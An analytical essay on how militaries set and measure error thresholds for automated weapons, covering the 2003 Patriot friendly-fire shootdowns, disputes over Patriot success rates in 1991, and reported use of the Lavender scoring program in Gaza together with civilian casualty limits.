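Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. Investigators thought this made the accident more likely. But the missing codes might have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the aircraft's entire IFF system.

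The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, concluded that the crew depended on one source of identification, the encrypted IFF, which failed.

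The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire based on a broad classification and an unanswered query, but a real attack was unlikely to begin with. Aircraft normally launch anti-radiation missiles, and CBS News reported that no Iraqi aircraft were opposing the coalition that night. The crew could not be certain that none would appear, but they needed much stronger evidence before firing.

US Central Command put more weight on the broken transponder. Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, although early reports claimed that it had returned outside a safe zone.

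Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. Hawley's 2007 report puts it at less than 10 seconds, while the British inquiry puts it at about a minute. The British figure is probably more reliable because it comes from a dedicated investigation of the accident. It also makes the crew's training more important, since they could have made at least one further check in a minute.

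### An American jet fires on a Patriot

On 24 March, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The Associated Press reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, but nobody was hurt. According to Government Executive, the Patriot's crew had left it in automatic mode while they took cover, and the system had misidentified the jet as an enemy.

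The pilot, who believed an enemy missile system was targeting him, made much the same mistake as the crew that shot down the Tornado. He would have had some reason to be afraid even if he had known it was a Patriot. Many allied pilots considered the Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile, according to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, which an article about the clash on the website Trench Art draws on. When a Patriot tracked their aircraft, pilots released chaff to confuse its radar, manoeuvred violently and called radar planes for help.

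A count of shootdowns leaves out this disruption and the danger that frightened pilots posed to Patriot crews. The Air Force insisted that the F-16 pilot who attacked a Patriot radar had not known whose it was, but another F-16 pilot was pleased that there was one less Patriot radar to target them.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a Patriot fired. They had crews put the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The computers could still select targets, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

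This added a human decision but attached it to the wrong control. An officer might sensibly ready a launcher while still deciding whether to fire, but with the computer in automatic mode and a target already selected, readying the launcher was the last step before launch.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala. Patriot crews there were on high alert because they had been told to expect heavy chemical attacks. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position, and each report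 made the others more convincing.

According to Hawley, the tactical director (the officer in charge of the battle at the command center) ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Riggs's Army sources told him that the crew could have opened a display showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles left before anyone could check.

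White saw the missiles coming and turned, but they followed him. About 100 miles to the south, the second F/A-18 in his flight then appeared on another Patriot crew's screen as a ballistic missile. That crew had orders to launch, but they had more time. Their officers waited to examine the flight data, and the second jet survived.

### What was on the screen?

Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile, and Hawley described the error the same way in 2007. But in 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false track and that the crew had fired at nothing. The Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, carries its own radar to find its target as it closes in. In Hawley's later account, the interceptor found no missile and homed in on White's jet, which happened to be nearby.

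Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed the Patriot's poor results in 1991, suggested a way to combine the two explanations. Patriots close together might have picked up one another's radar signals and produced false targets, which their computers then matched to real aircraft. The Army command responsible for the Patriots also said interference might have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

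Central Command's investigators found that agreement between batteries made the operators "increasingly confident". If Postol is right, the batteries' radars suffered from the same interference, so their agreement added little evidence and the operators were wrong to become more confident.

The accounts also disagree about what the command center ordered. The Washington Post reported an order to launch two missiles, whereas Hawley and Riggs describe an order to ready the launchers. Investigators may have called it a launch order because of its effect. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch, a recommendation he considered hindsight bias. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

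These questions may be impossible to settle. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown could check the crew's memories against the ship's computer tapes, but Riggs reported that none of this Patriot battalion's electronic recorders were working.

### Taking away the authority to fire

The Air Force had operational control of the Army's Patriots. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless its controllers authorised each shot. Hawley thought this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. According to Trench Art, commanders also prohibited fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF.

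The crews had become more cautious too. Riggs's sources told him that the day after White's death, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with its command center. It still had authority to fire in that situation, so the Air Force's order had apparently not yet reached it. Its officers no longer trusted the system, so they held their fire. The sources believed the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

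After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the Navy left its rules of engagement unchanged. In 2003, two false positives quickly led to a much stricter rule. One likely reason is that the service with the power to change the rule also had pilots at risk. The stricter rule did no visible harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop. If Iraq had fired a large salvo, many soldiers could have died because of the rule.

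### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board and Hawley provide the main figures for the war. The last three rows follow from them.

| Iraq war, 2003 | |
|---|---|
| Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged | 9 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down | 2 |
| Aircrew killed | 3 |
| US Patriot engagements | 11 |
| Coalition flights | about 41,000 |
| Share of engagements that hit friends | 18% |
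| Friendly flights per missile engaged | about 4,600 |
| Friendly flights per shootdown | about 20,500 |

The board rounded the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles to 4,000 to one. Iraq launched at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Army report described by the Arms Control Association, and counting all of them lowers the ratio to about 1,800 to one. CBS News counts 12 engagements, three of them with friendly aircraft, apparently because it includes the F-16. With so few engagements, the 18 percent figure is only a rough guide to how often the Patriot would hit friendly aircraft in another war.

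The board judged the Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Eight of the nine intercepts were clear successes, and the ninth probably was too. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. A single Scud had killed 28 Americans at Dhahran in 1991, so the Patriots could easily have saved more lives than they took.

The threshold may still have been wrong. The three deaths were necessary only if stricter rules would have let some of the nine missiles through. The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and narrower criteria for that category would almost certainly not have affected the defense against ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 is a harder case, because a few seconds spent checking a target's speed could matter against a rocket with a 90-second flight. Even so, the crew farther south made that check and spared the second jet.

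### Three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board identified three main problems. The first was the poor performance of the encrypted IFF. The board wanted the IFF repaired and extra protection added, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The second was that air defense systems did not share their data. Patriots, Navy ships and radar planes lacked the connections and the ability to match tracks from different radars, although people tended to assume that they routinely exchanged data and agreed on which track was which. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest contact, and sometimes even that link was weak.

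The third was how the Patriot operated. Its largely automatic procedures and its crews' training to trust the software suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

The first two problems left crews with weaker evidence about each target, and the third let them fire too readily. Better IFF and shared data would therefore have helped even if the threshold had stayed the same. When Raytheon commented on the findings, its spokesman emphasised the first two problems, noting that they went beyond the Patriot, rather than the third, which concerned the company's own product.

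### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

The shootdowns have been traced to the Patriot's design. Engineers had automated many tasks and left the rest to the operators, without working out what the remaining tasks were or whether people could do them well. In tests, the system misclassified aircraft, but developers looked for technical fixes and users heard little about the problem. The Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged crews to trust the system without question. Their training rewarded them for completing routine drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key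 positions. By 2003, the crews had a strong automation bias.

Hawley did not mainly blame the operators, who had done what the Army taught them. The Army's own board of inquiry also criticised the drills and called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. In a later operational test, crews still made similar mistakes even though programmers had revised the software to address the failures in Iraq. This supports the view that the problem went beyond faulty software.

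This explains why such errors were likely, but not why they happened to these particular crews. Up to 40 American Patriot units took part in the war, and most never hit a friendly aircraft, though their crews had similar training. Hawley himself says that specialists can predict what kinds of mistakes people will make with automation much better than they can predict when or how often those mistakes will happen. The missing communications equipment, the failed transponder and possibly the radar interference help explain where the errors occurred.

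### Where the tolerance came from

Most of the decisions that raised the risk of the shootdowns came before 2003. The Army had abandoned its early caution about automatic mode, cut training and only partly fixed the misclassification problem. The known changes to the firing rules during the war made them stricter. Commanders first put launchers on standby, and the Air Force then took away the crews' authority to fire.

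Wartime haste made things worse. The Army put a battery into action without its communications equipment. According to the Army's 2003 information paper, units worked out "on the fly" how to integrate their defenses with those of other American and allied forces. Commanders also kept the Patriots running after seeing the false tracks. Joseph Cirincione, who had investigated the Patriot for Congress after the 1991 war, told CBS that the Army should have shut the system down. But keeping it running was defensible, because shutting it down would have left troops exposed to the missiles Iraq was firing.

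The failure to warn people is harder to defend. Riggs found that nobody had told aircrews that Patriots were displaying friendly aircraft as missiles. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said that the only warning his son's squadron received was the news of the Tornado. Warning pilots would not have let any Iraqi missiles through. The Army passed up a precaution that required little more than a message, as it had in 1991 when it gave no order to restart the computers at Dhahran.

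The Army's tolerance for Patriot errors came partly from the 1991 Gulf War. The Army believed, on weak evidence, that the Patriot had stopped nearly every Scud, so it came to trust the system's automatic mode. The Navy, by contrast, had become readier to fire after the Stark failed to stop an attack.

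## Measuring error rates during a war

An institution can choose how much error to accept only if it knows how often its system errs. The Army used the Patriot in 1991 and 2003 without knowing its error rate. Measuring rare errors takes a very large number of trials, and in combat the outcome may go unseen or unrecorded. The people who count a weapon's successes may also have built or bought it.

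### The rule of three

Suppose a force wants proof that a battery fires on fewer than one friendly track in 10,000. If the true error rate is p, the battery handles one friendly track correctly with probability 1 − p. If the tracks are independent, it handles n of them in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, testers need enough tracks that a battery with error rate p would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

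(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

**n ≈ 3 / p**

Under the statistical rule of three, testers need about 30,000 friendly tracks without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a battery's error rate is below a limit of one in 10,000. If the battery makes one mistake, they need about 47,000. An exercise with 1,000 friendly tracks and no mistakes shows only that the rate is below three in 1,000, which is 30 times the limit.

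Even 30,000 error-free test tracks are weak evidence if the test conditions don't resemble combat. If every aircraft in the test has a working transponder, testers learn nothing about how the crew treats an aircraft whose transponder has failed. New software also makes earlier trials less informative. According to GAO, the Army changed the Patriot's software within a week of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and twice more after the Patriot began engaging Scuds.

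### Two errors in 11 engagements

In the 2003 Iraq war, two of 11 US Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with that record. At the lower end, a Patriot would make two or more errors in 11 engagements only 2.5 percent of the time. At the upper end, it would make two or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time:

Lower end: 1 − (1 − p)^11 − 11p(1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 2.3%

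Upper end: (1 − p)^11 + 11p(1 − p)^10 + 55p²(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, so p = 52%

The true rate could therefore have been anywhere from about one engagement in 44 to one in two. Two shootdowns were enough for Hawley to call the 18 percent rate unacceptable, but the Army would need a more precise rate to tell whether a later version was safer. If the true rate were 18 percent, the Patriot would have an 11 percent chance of getting through its next 11 engagements without shooting down a friendly aircraft, even without any improvement.

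Dividing by flights instead of engagements does not make the estimate more precise. Two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition flights are compatible with a rate anywhere from one in 170,000 to one in 5,700, so even that much air traffic was not enough to show that the Patriot met a limit of one in 10,000 flights.

A perfect record is also less impressive when it covers few attempts. A defense that stops 72 percent of missiles will stop nine out of nine about 5 percent of the time. In *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information called the Army's claim of a perfect record in Iraq "at best, a wild twisting of the facts", because the Army had documented 23 Iraqi launches and only nine intercepts. The Army's claim makes sense if the Patriot is judged only on missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, but Samson's objection makes sense if it is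 judged on every missile Iraq launched.

### What counted as stopping a Scud

In 1991 the U.S. Army and its critics disagreed about what counted as a Patriot success and how many there had been. Patriot crews had fired at least one missile at each of about 44 Iraqi Scuds, which were modified for longer range. The published success rate fell for more than a year afterward.

| Date | Source | Share of engaged Scuds | What counted |
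|---|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 98% (41 of 42) | "Intercepted" |
| March 1991 | Army | 96% (45 of 47) | Intercepted |
| December 1991 | Army | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted |
| April 1992 | Army | 59% (about 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel) | The same, after a second study |
| April 1992 | Army | 52% | Warhead destroyed |
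| April 1992 | Army | 25% | Warhead destroyed, with high confidence |
| September 1992 | GAO | 9% | Strong evidence that the warhead was destroyed |

The wartime claims relied partly on a misleading signal. The 1991 Patriot was designed to explode near a Scud and hit it with metal fragments, so a flash in the sky did not prove a hit. Its computer recorded a "probable kill" if the missile exploded at the target's predicted position. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992), the computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the maximum distance for a likely kill. On the Patriot's first day of use in Israel, batteries reported hits on Scuds that went on to explode on the ground.

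After the war the Army scored each engagement as a warhead kill, a mission kill or no kill. According to Hildreth's review for Congress, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992), a mission kill meant that the Patriot had diverted the Scud and the Scud had done no significant damage in the defended area. That standard is reasonable for a defender, since a warhead that lands in empty desert hurts nobody, but these Scuds often broke up and swerved by themselves, so a harmless impact did not prove that a Patriot had caused it. Hildreth also criticised the lack of a category for unknown outcomes.

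Israeli officials used a stricter standard and counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. A diverted Scud was less of a success for Israelis because they lived where the warheads and debris fell. The Israeli military also wanted to know what the Patriots were hitting so it could stop wasting interceptors on harmless debris.

The Army's Patriot program office scored its own weapon with help from Raytheon, the manufacturer. The Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for the analysis by April 1992. A high score helped both the office and Raytheon, and it helped officials justify more money for the Patriot and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. But officials did not necessarily lie. The House committee thought that Bush and his commander in the Gulf, General Norman Schwarzkopf, probably did not know that their claims were false.

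### Postol's video analysis

MIT professor Theodore Postol first challenged the Army using damage reports from Israel. His article, published in the winter of 1991–92, showed that damage was greater after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96 percent success rate. Much of the article concerned claims linking the Patriot to the Strategic Defense Initiative, so he too had an interest in a broader debate.

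Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis then used television footage to analyse 33 attempts to hit a Scud, about 38 percent of all attempts in the war (Lewis and Postol, 1993, *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*). The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud flew about 70 metres between frames. The fireball from an exploding Patriot stayed almost still, so it marked a fixed point in the sky.

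Lewis and Postol found the first frame that showed the fireball and measured the distance on the screen from its centre to the Scud. They then divided this by the distance the Scud moved on the screen between frames. A camera that views the Scud's path at an angle shortens both distances equally, so the ratio stays the same as long as the fireball lies on or near that path. They called an attempt a clear miss if the ratio was at least three. For one attempt over Riyadh on 26 January, it was about nine:

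9 × 70 metres = 630 metres

The Patriot could have exploded at any moment between two video frames, which adds an uncertainty of up to 70 metres. But it had to explode within a few metres of the Scud to have a good chance of destroying it. Lewis and Postol found no unambiguous case in which a Patriot had destroyed a warhead.

Six physicists who had served on an American Physical Society panel on the dispute later reviewed it in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). They found most of the objections to the video analysis weak, although they did not analyse the tapes themselves. By then Lewis and Postol had scored 27 to 29 engagements and counted at least 26 failures. The Army's 59 percent success rate allowed only 18 failures among all 44 engagements. The two counts are therefore incompatible, even if Patriots stopped every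 Scud that the cameras missed.

### Objections to the videos

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports that experts from universities, industry and government rejected the tapes as evidence of hits or misses. They pointed out that the cameras used in Patriot tests take 120 to 250 frames a second, that one camera cannot measure distance in three dimensions, and that broadcasters may have spliced different engagements together. GAO did not do a technical review of the videos itself. The tapes' slower frame rate matters when a Patriot explodes close to a Scud, but it cannot make a hit look like a miss of 630 metres.

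A better objection concerns how Lewis and Postol scored the other cases. *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999) sorts 29 of the engagements by the main reason Lewis and Postol scored each one as a failure. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon.

| Main reason for scoring a failure | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 |
| Only clear misses on video | 4 |
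| Bright object leaves the fireball apparently unchanged | 3 |
| Flash when the object hits the ground | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

Stein and colleagues accepted the first eight as failures, but argued that a Scud with a disabled warhead would keep falling along much the same path, and that its impact or leftover fuel could cause a flash. Lewis and Postol would then, they said, score a successful interception as a failure. Stein and colleagues also reported that in two of the engagements with only clear misses, searchers had found Scud debris with holes from Patriot fragments or with Patriot parts embedded in it.

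If that debris came from those engagements, the video method can be wrong about even an apparently clear miss. Outsiders could not check, because the Army kept its scores for individual Scuds secret. Sullivan and colleagues doubted that fuel explained the flashes, because fuel would have had to reach the ground in one engagement after another and because six of the 18 flashes they counted came with extensive damage.

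GAO's 9 percent is the share of engagements with strong evidence of a kill, about four of 44, and Patriots may have destroyed other warheads without leaving such evidence. The true rate could be as high as the Army's own 59 percent, or below 9 percent if some of those four kills are doubtful. The low end is more likely, because Moshe Arens, Israel's former defense minister, and Dan Shomron, its wartime chief of staff, both said in 1993 that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, where about 16 of the engagements took place.

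### When no damage counted as a kill

The Army claimed more success in Saudi Arabia, where it had worse records, than in Israel. Israeli teams, working mostly in a city, searched quickly and systematically after each attack. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer from an Army laboratory investigated about a third of the engagements over five days in February and 19 in March. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, by which time people had often filled the crater and removed the debris.

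His draft report assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found warhead damage on the ground. GAO objected that some units had never looked. If s is the share of warheads that Patriots really destroy, and d is the chance that searchers find the damage when a warhead explodes, this assumption produces a reported success rate of:

**s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)**

Suppose Patriots destroy 10 percent of warheads, and any warhead whose explosion isn't found is counted as destroyed. The reported success rate would be 19 percent if searchers found nine in ten explosions, but 73 percent if they found only three in ten. These search rates are hypothetical, but they show that poor searching alone could produce a figure like the Army's 70 percent for Saudi Arabia. Duds also inflate the rate, because a warhead that would have failed to explode anyway looks like a Patriot success.

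Battery crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because they feared the recorders would make the system malfunction. Operators could print data about a track by pressing a button, but this is easy to forget during an attack. According to Hildreth, the Army had such printouts for only about a fifth of the warhead kills it claimed. It filled many of the gaps with a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls to keep itself informed. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

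Secrecy made these faults harder to find. Saudi officials limited public discussion and filming of the damage. In 1994 the Pentagon turned down an offer from the American Physical Society to compare the videos with the Army's classified data, saying that another review would add little.

The Army also left false positives out of its score and did not report how many there were or what harm they did. According to the House committee, at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired were aimed at debris or false targets. On 25 January 1991, three Patriots fell back on Tel Aviv and exploded, two of them in residential areas. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), an Israeli newspaper reported one person killed and 44 wounded. The Army blamed Scuds that the Patriots had missed, but a cameraman had filmed what happened, and an Israeli defense spokesman acknowledged that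 the Patriots had caused the damage. Without the film, the Army might have treated the damage as a reason to fire more Patriots.

In 1997 GAO found that the Pentagon and manufacturers had also made inflated or unverifiable claims about weapons other than the Patriot used in 1991, including the F-117 stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs.

### What combat can teach

Combat exposes a weapon to conditions that no test range can reproduce. The Army said the Patriot's new interceptor had passed all its engineering tests against missiles before the 1991 war. During the war, crews faced Scuds that broke up in flight, spiralled as they fell and filled the radar with false targets. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that armed forces should treat combat as an extension of testing. They suggested assigning technical staff to collect the data, because crews under attack have no time to do it. Stein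 and colleagues, who disagreed with them on much else, agreed that thorough data gathering and independent assessment were important.

The clock error at Dhahran shows the value of such data. According to GAO, two weeks before the Scud hit the barracks, Army officials received Israeli data showing that the Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running, which led them to correct the software. The correction reached Dhahran the day after the attack, but without the Israeli data the Army might not have learned of the fault until people had died.

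By 2003 the Army had better evidence of its successes. Other sensors had observed eight of the nine missile engagements well enough for the Defense Science Board to count them as successes. But the board often had too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

Patriots had many chances to misidentify friendly aircraft during the war. To learn the most from the war, the Army would have had to record every friendly aircraft that a Patriot misclassified as a missile, including those the crew did not fire on. These errors probably far outnumbered the two shootdowns, so counting them could have given a much more precise error rate, and the Army could have started counting before anyone died.

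## When civilians bear the errors

Soon after Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003, the US Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire. Civilians on the enemy's side have no military service to intervene for them. If a force gives their deaths little weight in the threshold formula, it will attack on weaker evidence. It is difficult to prove that a force does this, because bombing suspected militants differs from air defense in many ways besides who is killed by mistake.

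The most detailed public account of such a case concerns Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence reportedly used to find people to bomb in Gaza. The war there began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war. The Israeli military denies much of what they said.

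### From a score to a bomb

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Officers chose the Lavender score above which a person became a target.

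In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to investigate each person at length before adding them to the target list. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank. Officers could investigate a few dozen commanders by hand, but not tens of thousands of junior men whom Israel had never routinely tracked.

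About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved its general use. From then on, the sources said, officers essentially had to treat its output as an order and did not have to look at the evidence behind it. Four of the six sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people.

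The only remaining check for junior targets was that an officer confirmed the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women, often by listening to a recording of the person's voice. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said this took about 20 seconds and that he had "zero added value as a human". A person still authorised each attack, but only nominally, as with a Patriot crew that approves every recommendation. The check could detect that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind.

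A Patriot crew has to decide within seconds because a missile may be on its way. Most of Lavender's targets were at home with their families, and the time pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. Spending half an hour on each person would take 18,500 hours, or a little over two weeks for 100 analysts working 12 hours a day. The longer checks would have slowed the bombing, but a large intelligence service could have done them.

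### What the 90 percent left out

The sample was large enough for its purpose, because a few hundred checks are enough to detect an error rate near 10 percent. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 14 percent. Among 37,000 marked people, that is roughly 2,600 to 5,200 mistakes, with a best estimate of 3,700.

The definition of a correct answer is a bigger problem. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a marked policeman as a correct identification, and the share of marked people who were not combatants would have been higher than 10 percent.

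Officers also changed the threshold after the check. On days without enough targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. A lower threshold adds people who look less like militants than those already on the list, so a larger share of the new names are mistakes. For example, a list of 30,000 people with a 10 percent error rate would contain 3,000 mistakes. If officers lowered the threshold to add 7,000 people, 40 percent of them wrongly, the list would contain 5,800 mistakes. Its error rate would be about 16 percent, although the last sample check had found 10 percent.

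Once a force has killed the people who most clearly matched its targeting criteria, militants make up a smaller share of those who remain. By the threshold formula, the force should then demand stronger evidence before firing, so a shortage of targets doesn't justify lowering the threshold.

Lavender's error rate also depends on the denominator. The 10 percent is a share of the people it marked. As a share of everyone in Gaza who was not a militant, 3,700 mistakes come to about one person in 600, which makes the program sound very accurate. Nobody has the error rate of officers who investigate junior suspects by hand, which would matter most for judging the army's choice. B. defended Lavender by comparing it with human judgment, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He may have been right about that soldier, but the army could have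 paired the program with a real review.

### Mistaken targets and accepted bystanders

Civilians die in these strikes in two ways. The target may not be a combatant, which is a false positive. The force may also attack knowing that other people are in the house. Those deaths are not identification errors, because the officer who approves the strike has accepted them in advance.

Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, after previously allowing none. It approved more than 100 on several occasions when the target was a battalion or brigade commander. B. recalled that the limit for junior militants started at 15, fell to five after a week and then rose again. Another officer, A., remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service.

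The table shows what 1,000 strikes would do if 10 percent of targets were mistaken and every strike killed its target. The averages of five and 15 bystanders are hypothetical.

| Average bystanders killed per strike | 0 | 5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militants killed | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| People wrongly targeted | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bystanders killed | 0 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| of these, killed beside a wrongly targeted person | 0 | 500 | 1,500 |
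| Civilians killed per militant | 0.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 |

The limit on bystander deaths can affect the death toll far more than the 10 percent error rate, which drew most of the attention. If 1,000 strikes kill an average of five bystanders each, halving the error rate by calling off 50 mistaken strikes would save 300 lives. Reducing the average to four bystanders would save 1,000.

Strikes typically killed fewer bystanders than the permitted maximum. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 war deaths in total in the first six weeks. A thousand strikes that each killed a target and 15 bystanders would have killed 16,000 people. If the army bombed 2,000 junior targets in those weeks, as B.'s phrase "thousands of people" suggests, each strike killed at most 7.5 people on average, including the target.

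Other errors raised the number of deaths without any military gain. According to +972 Magazine, software miscounted the civilians in each household, and on several occasions the target had left before the bomb fell. An officer who enforced a limit of 15 civilian deaths could therefore exceed it without knowing, or kill a family without hitting the target.

### The military's answer

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) gives the military's statement in full. The military denies that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It describes Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It says analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike rather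 than approve deaths by category. It adds that most munitions were precision-guided, and "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both can be true if officers ignored the directives, or if a 20-second check counted as an independent examination. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris that tries to reconcile the accounts, notes that the military did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Days after the first denial, a military spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, UPI (2024) reported.

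The weakest part of the statement is its denial that any such system predicts who is a militant, because the evidence for a scoring program does not come only from anonymous officers. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, that it had used the tool in the fighting of May 2021, and that people made the final decisions.

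The sample check, the 90 percent figure, the approval, the 20 seconds and the limits for junior targets all depend on the officers' accounts, at least in Abraham's investigation. The officers also disagree about dates. One, whom +972 Magazine calls E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. By other accounts, the military approved Lavender about two weeks into the war and began using its full list weeks after that. If E. is right, Lavender in its approved form led to far fewer strikes than the 37,000 figure suggests. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection, though it described the evidence as pointing to more concern with speed than with accuracy.

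Later reporting has supported the claim about bystanders more than the claims about Lavender. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military acknowledged it had changed its rules of engagement after the attack, and said its forces had obeyed the law.

In August 2025 Emma Graham-Harrison and Yuval Abraham reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters were 17 percent of the total. The Israeli military disputed the figures. The count of fighters leaves out those Israel could not name, and both counts cover every kind of attack, so they are weak evidence of Lavender's accuracy. But they make it hard to believe that civilian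 deaths were rare.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point, describes a large Israeli facial recognition program at checkpoints in Gaza, reportedly used for mass surveillance and to collect biometric data without people's knowledge or consent.

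### American limits in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan

US forces have also set thresholds for expected civilian deaths. If a strike is expected to kill more civilians than the "non-combatant casualty value", it needs approval from a higher commander. US forces can change this value without any change in the law.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that July. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and the secretary approved all of them, so the requirement did little beyond recording who had authorized them.

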